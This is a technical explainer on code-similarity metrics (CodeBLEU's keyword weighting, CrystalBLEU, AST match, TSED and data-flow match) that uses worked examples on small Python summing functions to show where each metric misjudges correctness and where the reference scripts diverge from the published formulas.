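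The weights depend on which words are listed as keywords. The copy in Salesforce's repository lists 50 words for Java and 107 for C#. The C# list includes `true`, `false` and `null`, but the Java list doesn't, so these tokens count five times as much in C# as in Java. The C# list also includes `value`, `add` and `on`, which C# reserves only in certain contexts and programmers often use as ordinary names. The script also splits code at white space and looks up whole tokens, so in normally formatted Python, `else:` is a single token that isn't on any keyword list and gets the low weight.

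### Deleting what every program shares

In *CrystalBLEU*, Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel (2022) take the opposite view of common tokens. They observe that two unrelated pieces of code can share many n-grams because the language is verbose and programmers follow the same conventions. They call these *trivially shared n-grams*. Nearly every Python function contains `def`, `(` and `) :`, so finding them in both programs is little evidence that the programs are related. On this view, keywords should count less than other tokens because they are so common.

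GitHub's *CrystalBLEU* page gives the procedure:

1. Take a large body of code in the language and split it into tokens.
2. Count every n-gram of one to four tokens, all in a single list.
3. Keep the k most frequent, with k = 500 in the example.
4. Compute BLEU as usual, ignoring the n-grams on that list.

If F is the list, the precision for each length becomes

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g\notin F}\min\left(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{g\notin F}\mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

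CrystalBLEU removes the ignored n-grams from both the numerator and the denominator, so containing them neither raises nor lowers a candidate's score. The method needs no grammar or keyword list, and it works on incomplete code.

To see the effect on the summing programs, suppose F contains only `def`, `for`, `in`, `return`, `(`, `)`, `:`, `=` and the 2-gram `) :`. V4 then scores 0.94, V3 0.85, V2 0.20 and V1 0.08 with smoothing. The order is the same as with BLEU, but V1's score falls by the largest proportion because most of what a renamed program shares with the original is routine syntax. The published keyword formula instead raises V1's score for the same tokens that CrystalBLEU removes.

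The better approach depends on which programs are being compared. If both attempt the same task, a shared `for` is useful because it suggests that both use a loop, but it is almost no evidence of similarity between two arbitrary programs in the language.

### Telling related programs from unrelated ones

To measure the benefit, Eghbali and Pradel proposed *distinguishability*, which is a metric's average score on equivalent pairs divided by its average score on non-equivalent pairs:

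$$d=\frac{\text{average score on equivalent pairs}}{\text{average score on non-equivalent pairs}}$$

A distinguishability of 1 means that the averages are the same, and higher is better. With R as the reference, smoothed BLEU averages 0.15 on the two equivalent variants and 0.91 on the two wrong ones, so its distinguishability is 0.16.

They evaluated CrystalBLEU on two existing datasets, BigCloneBench (a large collection of Java clones) and Concode (Java methods with descriptions), and on a new dataset of equivalent programs from ShareCode, an online coding platform. They report that CrystalBLEU distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU.

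Zhou, Alon and colleagues, in *CodeBERTScore* (2023), ran a similar comparison on the ShareCode data. In each language they drew 1,000 pairs of solutions to the same problem and 1,000 pairs of solutions to different problems:

| Distinguishability | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 |

CrystalBLEU does much better than BLEU in both languages, and CodeBLEU does worse than BLEU. But the non-equivalent pairs here solve different problems, so the test measures how well a metric separates related programs from unrelated ones. It includes no pairs like R and V3, which have almost the same text but behave differently. Other researchers have since retested CrystalBLEU on pairs of that kind.

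The ratio is also easy to inflate. If a metric gives every equivalent pair 0.6 and every other pair 0.3, its distinguishability is 2. Squaring the scores keeps the pairs in the same order but raises the ratio to 4, and taking the tenth power raises it to 1,024. Zhou and colleagues did this to their own metric, which compares tokens through a neural network's internal representations, and got a distinguishability of 10,000. They concluded that the measure isn't reliable and can't replace human ratings or running the code. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Part of CrystalBLEU's gain could also be inflation, because deletion pushes the scores of unrelated pairs towards zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio even if the ranking barely changes.

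Other evaluations of CrystalBLEU gave mixed results. In the later version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues compared the metrics with programmers' ratings of short Python snippets and with test results on HumanEval problems. CrystalBLEU agreed with the ratings somewhat better than BLEU did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.411 against 0.374, but it agreed with the test results less well than BLEU in all four languages. The difference was negligible in Python (0.391 against 0.393) and small in Java (0.471 against 0.481), but larger in JavaScript (0.118 against 0.248) and C++ (0.046 against 0.112).

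One of their examples shows a problem that deletion doesn't solve. The reference is a Java function that returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate returns only whether the item is in the list, and another returns the correct position but loops over the list by index. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the first candidate higher, although all three functions use the same variable names.

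### How many n-grams to delete

Routine syntax still inflates the scores if the list is too short, but the metric starts to ignore what makes a program distinctive if the list is too long. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), Eghbali and Pradel recommend a length of k = 500 and found that values from 100 to 1,000 work well for Java and C++. *David vs. Goliath* used 500 for scripts in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, although the recommended range comes from two much larger languages. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) used only 50.

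These settings delete different kinds of n-gram. A sequence can't occur more often than any of the tokens in it, so single tokens tend to rank highest in a list that pools all four lengths. A list of 50 will probably consist largely of punctuation, keywords and very common names, while a list of 500 has much more room for phrases such as `) : return`. Program length matters too, because a 12-token function like `add` has only 42 n-grams, and a list of 500 could easily remove most of those it shares with another program.

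Deletion can then reduce the score to zero. The add/sum pair shares ten n-grams (seven single tokens, two 2-grams and one 3-gram), all common in Python. If the list contains all ten, nothing is left to match, and two functions that do the same job score 0. Smoothing may not prevent this, because the BLEU module that Salesforce copied from NLTK returns 0 before smoothing if no single tokens match. A CrystalBLEU of 0 on short programs may therefore mean only that their names differ.

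The scores also depend on the code used to build the list. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022), a study of models that edit code, built its list from the training sets of its experiments. A team with different training data would get a different list and could score the same two programs differently. The example on PyPI's *CrystalBLEU* page omits the step that extracts n-grams, so a user who runs it on an ordinary list of tokens will count only single tokens.

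Two less drastic alternatives avoid choosing k. Zhou and colleagues ignore punctuation in their metric but keep arithmetic operators, and found that this improved agreement with both ratings and test results. They also describe weighting tokens by *inverse document frequency*, a standard technique from text search. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of documents that contain it, so a token found in every program gets a weight of 0, one found in half of them gets 0.7, and one found in 1% of them gets 4.6. Tokens lose influence gradually as they become more common, with no cut-off after the 500th most common token.

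## AST match: comparing syntax trees

Token-based scores fall sharply when names change, and those that split code at white space also ignore indentation. CodeBLEU's third component, *AST match*, avoids both problems by comparing abstract syntax trees. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses AST match outside CodeBLEU, as part of a method for training models to write secure code.

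### Counting subtrees

Ren and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. Parse both programs with tree-sitter, an open-source parser that covers many languages.
2. Drop the leaves of each tree, which hold the names.
3. List every subtree, meaning each remaining node together with everything below it.
4. Count the reference subtrees that also occur in the candidate.
5. Divide by the total number of reference subtrees.

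$$\mathrm{Match}_{\mathrm{ast}}=\frac{\mathrm{Count}_{\mathrm{clip}}(T_{\mathrm{cand}})}{\mathrm{Count}(T_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

"Clip" means the same as in BLEU, so a repeated subtree counts only as many times as it occurs in both programs. In the paper's first example, 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees occur in the candidate, for a score of 61.9%. The candidate converts its result to `float` instead of `int`, uses the name `c` instead of `d`, has `0.0` instead of `0`, and lacks a closing brace. AST match ignores names, so the other three differences must account for the eight unmatched subtrees.

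R, written with its normal line breaks and indentation, has this tree:

```
module
└─ function_definition
   ├─ identifier
   ├─ parameters
   │  └─ identifier
   └─ block
      ├─ expression_statement
      │  └─ assignment
      │     ├─ identifier
      │     └─ integer
      ├─ for_statement
      │  ├─ identifier
      │  ├─ identifier
      │  └─ block
      │     └─ expression_statement
      │        └─ assignment
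      │           ├─ identifier
      │           └─ binary_operator
      │              ├─ identifier
      │              └─ identifier
      └─ return_statement
         └─ identifier
```

Ten of the 22 nodes are leaves. The other 12 each head a subtree, so the denominator is 12. V1, V3 and V4 have exactly the same tree. V2's is much smaller:

```
module
└─ function_definition
   ├─ identifier
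   ├─ parameters
   │  └─ identifier
   └─ block
      └─ return_statement
         └─ call
            ├─ identifier
            └─ argument_list
               └─ identifier
```

V3 has the same tree as R because the drawing leaves out operators, and so does the software. Microsoft's *syntax match*, the script that computes this score, writes each subtree as a string of node types and compares the strings. For `s + x` the string is `(binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier))`. According to Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing*, the parser distinguishes named nodes from anonymous ones, which are literal pieces of text such as `if` or an opening bracket. The Tree-sitter function that writes the strings leaves out anonymous nodes, including `+` and `-`, so the string for `s - x` is the same.

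| | Subtrees of R found | AST match |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (correct, renamed) | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| V2 (correct, uses `sum`) | 1 of 12 | 0.08 |
| V3 (wrong, subtracts) | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| V4 (wrong, returns `x`) | 12 of 12 | 1 |

V2 matches R only in the parameter list. Even its return statement doesn't match, because it returns a function call where R returns a name. AST match has an AUC of 0.25 on these four programs, since V1 ties with both wrong programs and V2 scores below both. BLEU had an AUC of 0, so ignoring names helps a little.

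The same thing happens in published examples. The add/sum pair in the codebleu documentation has a syntax score of 1.0, and a version that multiplied the two numbers would also get 1.0. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable but still gets an AST match of 100 out of 100. They added data-flow match, which compares the links between variables, to catch such errors.

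### Why deep edits cost more

Changing a node changes every subtree that contains it. If the edit lies inside d nested subtrees and the reference has N subtrees in total, the score falls to about 1 − d/N. These small edits to R show the effect:

| Change to R | Result | Subtrees found | AST match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s = x + s` for `s = s + x` | same as R | 12 | 1 |
| `return s` moved before the loop | wrong | 9 | 0.75 |
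| `return 0` for `return s` | wrong | 8 | 0.67 |
| `return s` moved into the loop | wrong | 7 | 0.58 |
| `s = s + 1` for `s = s + x` | wrong | 4 | 0.33 |
| `s += x` for `s = s + x` | same as R | 4 | 0.33 |

`return 0` and `s = s + 1` each replace one name with a number. The first makes the function return zero for every list, and the second makes it count the numbers instead of adding them. The second loses twice as many subtree matches only because the change is deeper in the tree. `s += x` is a harmless change of style, but it loses just as many because the parser has a separate node type for that kind of assignment.

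AST match handles indentation better than BLEU. Moving `return s` into the loop can leave BLEU at 1, but it lowers AST match to 0.58 because the statement now belongs to a different block.

### Extra code and the choice of reference

AST match is a recall measure because its denominator counts only the reference's subtrees. If a candidate contains the reference program R followed by an unrelated function, 11 of R's 12 subtrees still match, all but the one rooted at the module, the node for the whole file. The score is 0.92, and adding a hundred more functions would not lower it.

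Extra code inside the function lowers the score because it changes the blocks around it. Adding `print(s)` before the return statement stops three subtrees from matching and lowers the score to 0.75. Adding `print(x)` inside the loop stops five from matching and lowers it to 0.58.

Swapping candidate and reference can change the score considerably. With R as the candidate and V2 as the reference, the one shared subtree is divided by 7 instead of 12, so the score is 0.14 instead of 0.08. The difference is larger if someone moves R's whole body into a helper function, `add_all`, and has `total` call it. Against R, the new program scores 0.92, because the metric ignores names and `add_all` has the same tree as the old `total`. With the new program as the reference, R scores 0.67, because it contains 12 of the new program's 18 subtrees.

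### What the script does differently

Microsoft's script omits the clipping in the published formula. It counts every reference subtree that occurs anywhere in the candidate, so one candidate subtree can match several in the reference. Suppose the reference is a function without parameters that sets ten variables to zero, and the candidate is the same function but sets only one. The reference has 24 subtrees, two for each assignment and four for the rest of the function. The candidate's single assignment matches all ten in the reference, which gives 20 matches. The empty parameter list also matches, so the score is 21/24, or 0.88. With clipping, there would be three matches and a score of 0.13.

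When there are several references, the script, unlike BLEU, adds up the matches against all of them and divides by their combined number of subtrees. If R and V2 are both references, an exact copy of R scores (12 + 1)/(12 + 7), or 0.68, and an exact copy of V2 scores 0.42. Adding a second correct solution to make scoring fairer therefore lowers the score of a perfect answer.

Before parsing, the script calls a function that removes comments, but it always passes Java as the language. Java comments start with two slashes, so Python comments, which start with `#`, stay in. The parser gives each comment a node, so adding a comment line directly under R's first line lowers the score to 0.83. In Python, two slashes mean integer division. If the function follows Java's rules, it turns `x = x // base` into `x = x`, and the comparison ignores the division.

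A high AST match doesn't even guarantee valid syntax, because the script scores candidates without checking for parse errors. Tree-sitter returns a tree for any text and marks where it skipped something or assumed a missing token. The printed strings include these marks (labelled `UNEXPECTED` or `MISSING` in Tree-sitter's source code), so damaged subtrees no longer match, but undamaged ones still count. For example, a copy of R with a stray bracket at the end of the last line won't run. But if the parser confines the error to that line, at least eight subtrees still match and the score is at least 0.67, compared with 0.08 for V2.

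### What refactoring does to the score

Refactoring is a natural weak point for a metric that compares structure. All these versions of R still return the sum:

| Refactoring of R | Subtrees found | AST match |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body moved into a helper function | 11 | 0.92 |
| Only the addition moved into a helper, `s = add(s, x)` | 5 | 0.42 |
| `while` loop with an index instead of the `for` loop | 4 | 0.33 |
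| Loop written as an expression, `sum(x for x in xs)` | 1 | 0.08 |
| Recursion: first number plus the total of the rest | 1 | 0.08 |

Extracting a function can lower the AST match score only slightly or by more than half, depending on how deeply the extracted code was nested. Every subtree that contained the code changes, because it now contains a call instead. Moving the addition into a helper preserves the subtree for `a + b`, but the seven subtrees that contained it no longer match.

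Programmers often tidy Python code by replacing a loop with a *comprehension*, a short notation for building a list. A loop that appends `x * x` to a list for every `x` in `xs` becomes `[x * x for x in xs]`. Comprehensions have their own node types, according to *Python Node Types*, the documentation of the code-analysis tool Sitting Duck. Only 2 of the original function's 15 subtrees, the parameter list and the multiplication, also appear in the new version, so the score is 0.13.

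The effect of reordering branches depends on their shape. A function that returns the larger of two numbers can test `a > b` and return `a`, otherwise `b`, or test `a <= b` and return `b`, otherwise `a`. The two versions have identical trees, so the score is 1. Swapping the branches without changing the test also scores 1, although the function then returns the smaller number. A second function returns `a - b` if `a > b` and otherwise 0. Reversing its test and swapping its branches preserves its behaviour but lowers the score. The contents of both branches still match, because a subtree can match wherever it occurs. The `if` statement, its `else` part and everything enclosing them don't match, so only 7 of 12 subtrees match and the score is 0.58.

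*ReCode* (2022), a benchmark that tests whether code-writing models cope with harmless changes to their prompts, measured such effects on a larger scale. Its prompts contain partial programs from HumanEval and from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. These are the average syntax scores between the original and changed versions:

| Change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the most frequent variable | 1.00 | 0.93 |
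| Swap operands | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Switch between `for` and `while` | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Insert code that never has any effect | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Turn the documentation string into comments | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The drops are much smaller than for R. The ReCode programs may have more subtrees outside the changed part, and the average may include prompts with nothing to change, such as programs without a loop. Swapping operands doesn't change the tree when both are plain names, as in R, but changing `s[i] == ch` to `ch == s[i]` does. The loss from comments fits the faulty comment removal in Microsoft's code, which ReCode used. A working remover would have deleted both the documentation string and the comments. Renaming scores 0.93 even though the comparison ignores names, so something else in those programs must have changed, perhaps the way incomplete code parses.

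### Tree edit distance

Another way to compare two trees is by *tree edit distance*, the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other (or the smallest total weight, if some edits count more than others). An edit deletes a node and moves its children up to its parent, inserts a node, or changes a node's type. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) used this distance to score translated code, and *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) used it to look for disguised copies.

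The best-known version for model-written code is TSED, "Tree Similarity of Edit Distance", which Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, extended from database queries to general programming languages. They parse both programs with tree-sitter and compute the distance Δ with an existing algorithm called APTED. They then divide by the number of nodes in the larger tree:

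$$\mathrm{TSED}=\max\left\{1-\frac{\Delta(G_1,G_2)}{\mathrm{MaxNodes}(G_1,G_2)},\;0\right\}$$

The maximum with 0 is there because two very different trees can need more edits than the larger one has nodes.

One example in the paper compares a function that returns the larger of two numbers using `if` and `else` with a function that just calls `max(a, b)`. Their trees have 18 and 13 named nodes. If every edit counts as 1, the shortest conversion of the first tree into the second has seven deletions, two insertions and one change of node type. The similarity is therefore 1 − 10/18, or 0.444, as the paper reports. AST match gives this pair only 0.09 with the longer function as the reference, because only one of its 11 subtrees appears in the shorter function.

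Among the summing programs, V1, V3 and V4 again score 1 because their trees are the same as R's. V2 needs 11 deletions and three changes of type, so it scores 1 − 14/22, or 0.36. TSED therefore misses the same differences as AST match and also ranks the two wrong programs above V2.

Unlike AST match, TSED penalises an edit equally at any depth in the tree, so `return 0` and `s = s + 1` both score 0.95, where AST match gave 0.67 and 0.33. Writing `s += x` takes three edits and scores 0.86 instead of 0.33. TSED is also symmetric if insertions and deletions have equal weight, which helps when comparing two variants where neither is the natural reference.

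Song and colleagues compared TSED with BLEU, with the overlap between the two programs' sets of tokens (*Jaccard similarity*), and with similarity ratings by GPT-4. On GPT-3.5's answers to programming problems in six languages, TSED had a Pearson correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with BLEU and Jaccard similarity, so it measures much the same thing as these token scores. In Python, 68% of the answers gave the same results as the reference when run, but the average TSED was only 0.19, so most correct answers evidently had quite different trees from the reference.

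They also used each metric to predict whether an answer would match the reference when run, with the threshold that worked best on the data. TSED was more accurate than BLEU in five of the six languages:

| | TSED accuracy | BLEU accuracy | Share of answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Java | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| JavaScript | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| TypeScript | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
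| Ruby | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Kotlin | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The last column is the accuracy of always predicting a match, assuming all the figures refer to the same answers. This rule is more accurate than TSED for every language except Kotlin. These results give little reason to use TSED as a test of correctness, though it may be an improvement on BLEU.

In another example from the paper, two Java fragments each loop over the numbers up to `n`, update a variable and return it, but they use different formulas. Their TSED is 0.8 and their BLEU is 0.359. Song and colleagues present this as a success, which it is if the goal is to find similar structure, but BLEU's lower score is a better guide to whether the programs compute the same thing.

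TSED's edit costs are adjustable. On Java, a cost of 0.8 for insertions and 1 for the other edits gave the highest correlation with GPT-4's ratings of structural similarity. Those ratings are an unreliable standard, because they changed by about 0.19 on average when GPT-4 scored the same programs again. Replacing the tree-sitter parser with another, ANTLR, weakened TSED's correlation with the other metrics.

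TSED is much faster than asking a language model to compare programs, but it can be slower than counting n-grams. In Song and colleagues' timings, it took from 0.8 times as long as BLEU in Ruby to 5.7 times as long in Java. Their table gives all times in milliseconds, but that would mean Jaccard similarity took 16 nanoseconds in Python, which is implausibly fast. If the times for TSED, BLEU and Jaccard similarity are really in seconds, TSED took about 23 milliseconds per Python pair, compared with 1.3 seconds for GPT-3.5.

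APTED's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the length of both programs can multiply the time by eight. Comparing thousands of variants with each other would take millions of such calculations. *Practical Threshold-based Tree Edit Distance Lower-Bounds* (2026) belongs to a line of work on lower bounds that are quick to compute. If the bound already shows that two trees are too far apart to be of interest, the search can skip the exact calculation.

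*Code Roulette* (2025), which studies how a model's code changes when its prompt changes, chose TSED because BLEU was a poor measure of similarity for generated code. The paper also warns that TSED measures differences in syntax and doesn't show whether two programs are equivalent.

### "AST similarity" can mean several things

Papers that report "AST similarity" may not all use the same measure. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) replaces the subtree count in the CodeBLEU formula with a score based on tree edit distance. With the AST term at its usual weight of a quarter, this change alone would raise V2's CodeBLEU by about 0.07.

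The similarity score can depend heavily on how the trees are compared. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Average similarity was 0.27 using edit distance over the whole tree, 0.82 using only the region that the repair had changed, and 0.94 using a Jaccard score that ignores nesting and order. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could conclude that the repairs changed most of the code or almost none of it.

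The approach that needs the least computation counts how often each node type occurs and ignores how the nodes are connected. *Is This the Same Code?* (2024), a study of tools that reconstruct source code from compiled programs, adds up the counts that two trees have in common and divides by the size of the larger tree. R and V2 share nine nodes (a module, a function definition, a parameter list, a block, a return statement and four identifiers), and the larger tree has 22, so the score is 9/22, or 0.41.

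*EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) treats the counts as a vector with 132 entries, one for each node type in Python's own parser. It compares two programs by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the node types occur in the same proportions. Once the vectors exist, each comparison takes 132 multiplications, however long the programs are.

By this measure, V1 and V4 score 1 against R, V3 scores 0.99 and V2 scores 0.77. V3 no longer scores 1 because Python's parser gives addition and subtraction separate nodes. Moving `return s` before or into the loop doesn't change the score, because the counts stay the same.

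Hajizadeh and Jana use the score to find pairs of correct programs that are similar in structure but run at different speeds, so that a model can learn how to make code faster from the differences between them. They require a cosine of at least 0.85, which would exclude the pair R and V2. Separate tests check that the programs are correct, so the cosine doesn't need to detect errors.

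## Data-flow match: comparing where values come from

V4 and the array-mean example from Ren and colleagues both return the wrong variable. This error hardly lowers BLEU and doesn't affect AST match, but CodeBLEU's fourth component, *data-flow match*, can detect it because the returned value comes from a different variable.

### The graph

CodeBLEU takes its data-flow graph from *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which describes a language model that reads code together with such a graph. Each node is one occurrence of a variable. An edge runs from one occurrence to another if the second gets its value from the first. In `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run to `v` from both variables on the right, so a reader can see where `v` gets its value, which isn't clear from its name.

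Each node is one occurrence of a variable, because the same name can hold different values at different times. In an example from Guo and colleagues, `x` occurs four times, the last time in `return x`. The returned value can come from the second or third occurrence, but not the first.

Microsoft's extraction code walks the syntax tree and records where each variable last received a value. When it reaches a variable's name, it looks up the source in that record. After an `if` statement, a variable may have several possible sources. The extraction code goes through each loop twice, so that a value computed at the end of one iteration can be a source at the start of the next.

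Guo and colleagues call this graph a semantic-level structure. Their model also takes the program's text as input, so it has access to operators that the graph leaves out, whereas data-flow match uses only the graph.

### From graph to score

The score takes four steps:

1. List every variable occurrence in the graph together with its sources.
2. Rename the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, by order of appearance.
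3. Drop the positions, so that an entry contains only names.
4. Compute the share of the reference's entries that also occur in the candidate.

$$\mathrm{Match}_{\mathrm{df}}=\frac{\mathrm{Count}_{\mathrm{clip}}(DF_{\mathrm{cand}})}{\mathrm{Count}(DF_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

In the first worked example from Ren and colleagues, the variable `d` occurs three times in the reference. The first occurrence is the parameter, which has no source, and the other two get their value from it. This gives one entry of "`var_0` from nothing" and two of "`var_0` from `var_0`". The candidate replaces one of the later `d`s with `c`. Nothing defines `c`, so it produces no entry, and the candidate matches two of the three reference entries, for a score of 66.7%. One of those two matches is the parameter entry, so half of the candidate's score comes from having a parameter.

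Microsoft's scoring script first discards occurrences that have no source and aren't a source for anything else, such as the function's own name. It also labels each entry `computedFrom` if the occurrence receives a new value, as on the left of an assignment, and `comesFrom` otherwise, and these labels have to match too. Unlike Microsoft's script for AST match, this one applies clipping.

### The summing programs

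R has nine entries. An arrow points from each occurrence back to its sources:

| Occurrence in R | Sources | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| `xs`, the parameter | none | `var_0` ← nothing |
| `s` in `s = 0` | `0` | `var_2` ← `var_1` |
| `0` | none | `var_1` ← nothing |
| `x` in `for x in xs` | `xs` | `var_3` ← `var_0` |
| `xs` in `for x in xs` | `xs` | `var_0` ← `var_0` |
| left-hand `s` in `s = s + x` | `s`, `x` | `var_2` ← `var_2`, `var_3` |
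| right-hand `s` in `s = s + x` | `s` | `var_2` ← `var_2` |
| `x` in `s = s + x` | `x` | `var_3` ← `var_3` |
| `s` in `return s` | `s` | `var_2` ← `var_2` |

The number 0 is in the list because Microsoft's helper functions treat every leaf of the tree whose text differs from its node type as a variable. The node for `+` has the type `+`, so they skip it, and they skip keywords for the same reason. A `0` has the type `integer`, so it counts as a variable. The `0` gets a lower number than `s` because the script numbers an entry's sources first.

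| | Entries of R found | Data-flow match |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (correct, renamed) | 9 of 9, sometimes 8 | 1, sometimes 0.89 |
| V2 (correct, uses `sum`) | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |
| V3 (wrong, subtracts) | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| V4 (wrong, returns `x`) | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |

V4's last entry is `var_3` ← `var_3`, where R has `var_2` ← `var_2`. R contains `var_2` ← `var_2` twice and V4 only once, so one of R's entries has no match. The measure is supposed to catch this bug, which lowers V4's score by one ninth. V3's score does not drop because no entry contains the operator.

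V2 has only two entries, one for the parameter and one for its use in `sum(xs)`. Both occur in R, but R's other seven entries have no counterpart in V2 because the loop is inside `sum`.

V1's score can vary from run to run because the extraction code merges the two rounds of a loop using a Python *set*, which has no fixed order. By default, the order of strings in a set can change each time Python starts, so the sources of the left-hand `s` may be listed as `s`, `x` or as `x`, `s`. V3 and V4 use the same names as R, so their sources are listed in the same order as R's. V1 uses `acc` and `item` instead, and in about half of all runs their order is the reverse of R's. The script treats the two orders as different, so in those runs V1 ties with V4 and scores below V3. In Java and C#, this can happen with any assignment that has two or more sources, even outside a loop.

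When V1 gets its full score, data-flow match has an AUC of 0.38 on these four programs, compared with 0.25 for AST match. In the other runs, data-flow match has an AUC of 0.13.

### What the links leave out

Ren and colleagues describe data-flow match as a measure of semantic similarity and use it to assess whether a program's logic is correct. Links between variables are part of what a program means, but V3 already shows that two programs can have identical links and different results. More edits to R show what else is missing:

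| Change to R | Result | AST match | Data-flow match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return s` moved before the loop | wrong | 0.75 | 1 |
| `return s` moved into the loop | wrong | 0.58 | 1 |
| `s = 1` for `s = 0` | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| `return 0` for `return s` | wrong | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| `s = s + 1` for `s = s + x` | wrong | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| `s += x` for `s = s + x` | same as R | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| `while` loop with an index | same as R | 0.33 | 0.78 |
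| unused line `n = len(xs)` added at the top | same as R | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The first two edits change when the return statement runs. The data-flow entry for `return s` is still `var_2` ← `var_2`, and it doesn't record the statement's position. AST match detects both edits, so on these programs the "syntactic" component detects the change in behaviour better than the "semantic" one.

Changing the starting value from 0 to 1 makes every total too high by one. The graph includes the constant, but renaming turns both 0 and 1 into `var_1`.

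The script also discards function names such as `sum` and `max`, because they have no links. With V2 as the reference, `return max(xs)` therefore scores 1, and so does `return xs`, which returns the list without summing it. R, V3 and V4 also score 1 against V2, because each has a parameter and uses it.

Conditions don't affect the links either. In the function that returns the larger of `a` and `b`, changing `>` to `<` leaves the score at 1. The graph records that the condition uses `a` and `b`, but has no link from the condition to the statements that depend on it.

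The Python rules also miss some real data flow. They treat `s += x` like `s = x` and record only `x` as a source, although the new value also depends on the old `s`. If the reference contains `s += x`, a candidate with `s = x` scores 1 even though it returns the last number in the list. `out.append(x)` creates no link from `x` to `out`, because only assignments, loops over a collection and default parameter values link one variable to another.

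The add/sum pair from the codebleu documentation gives a harder case. Suppose both functions subtract instead of adding:

- Candidate: `def add ( a , b ) : return a - b`
- Reference: `def sum ( first , second ) : return second - first`

For 5 and 3, the candidate returns 2 and the reference returns −2. Renaming turns `a` and `first` into `var_0`, and `b` and `second` into `var_1`. Each function has two parameters without a source and then uses each parameter once:

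| Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|
| `var_0` ← nothing | `var_0` ← nothing |
| `var_1` ← nothing | `var_1` ← nothing |
| `var_0` ← `var_0` | `var_1` ← `var_1` |
| `var_1` ← `var_1` | `var_0` ← `var_0` |

The script searches the whole candidate list for each reference entry, so the different order in the last two rows doesn't matter. All four entries match, so the data-flow score is 1, the same as for the original pair. The other three components don't change, because the two minus signs match each other just as the two plus signs did. CodeBLEU therefore gives this pair, whose outputs agree only when both inputs are equal, the same score as the original pair, whose outputs always agree.

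The score would change if both functions stored the result of the subtraction in a variable before returning it. The entry for that assignment would list its sources in order, `var_0`, `var_1` in one function and `var_1`, `var_0` in the other, so only five of six entries would match, giving a score of 0.83. Two functions that added the same values in opposite orders would also score 0.83, even though the order doesn't affect the sum.

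### One extra variable shifts the numbers

The largest drop in the table of edits comes from adding a line with no effect, `n = len(xs)`, at the top of R. The line introduces two new names, `len` and `n`, which take the numbers `var_1` and `var_2`. The numbers for the constant 0, `s` and `x` all go up by two, so most of their entries no longer match, even though their links haven't changed. Only three of R's nine entries still match, and one of those matches is a coincidence, because `var_1` ← nothing now stands for `len` instead of 0.

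Microsoft's file also contains an unused function that would rename the variables in each entry separately. With that function, the extra line would lower the score little or not at all. But `s` ← `s` and `x` ← `x` would both become `var_0` ← `var_0`, and V4 would score as high as R. Detecting the wrong return variable requires numbering variables consistently across the whole program, which makes the score sensitive to every variable introduced earlier.

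### Programs with no links

Some short programs have no data-flow links, so the denominator of the score is zero. For example, neither `''.join(['a', 'b', 'c'])` nor `def answer(): return 42` has any variables.

Microsoft's script returns 0 in this case and prints a warning that recommends ignoring the score. But the separate Microsoft script that combines the four components still counts the 0 at the usual weight of a quarter, so even an exact copy of the reference can't get a CodeBLEU above 0.75.

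In a larger test set, the warning appears only if none of the references has any links. Otherwise the script leaves references without links out of the data-flow score. Suppose a model copies 100 references exactly and 40 of them have no links. The score for the whole set is 1, but scoring the programs one at a time and averaging gives 0.6. This matters most for datasets of very short snippets, such as CoNaLa.

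An error in the extraction code can also produce an empty graph, because the script catches the error silently and continues with an empty list. A candidate whose extraction fails matches nothing, and a reference whose extraction fails drops out of the count. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the programs share no links, that the reference has none, or that extraction failed.

### Program dependence graphs

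Compiler researchers have long had a richer graph, the *program dependence graph*. *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering* (Horwitz and Reps, 1992) defines it for a small language with assignments, `if` statements, `while` loops and output. The graph's nodes are whole statements and conditions. Data edges connect a statement that sets a variable to the statements that may use that value. Control edges run from a condition to the statements that depend on it, and each is labeled with whether the condition must be true or false. Statements that always run have a control edge from a special entry node.

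If this kind of graph were adapted to Python, R's would have an entry node and four others: `s = 0`, the loop, `s = s + x` and `return s`. The addition depends on the loop, and the other three depend on the entry node. If `return s` moves into the loop, its control edge starts at the loop instead of the entry node. V3 also differs from R if the comparison includes the nodes' contents, because one of its nodes contains a minus sign.

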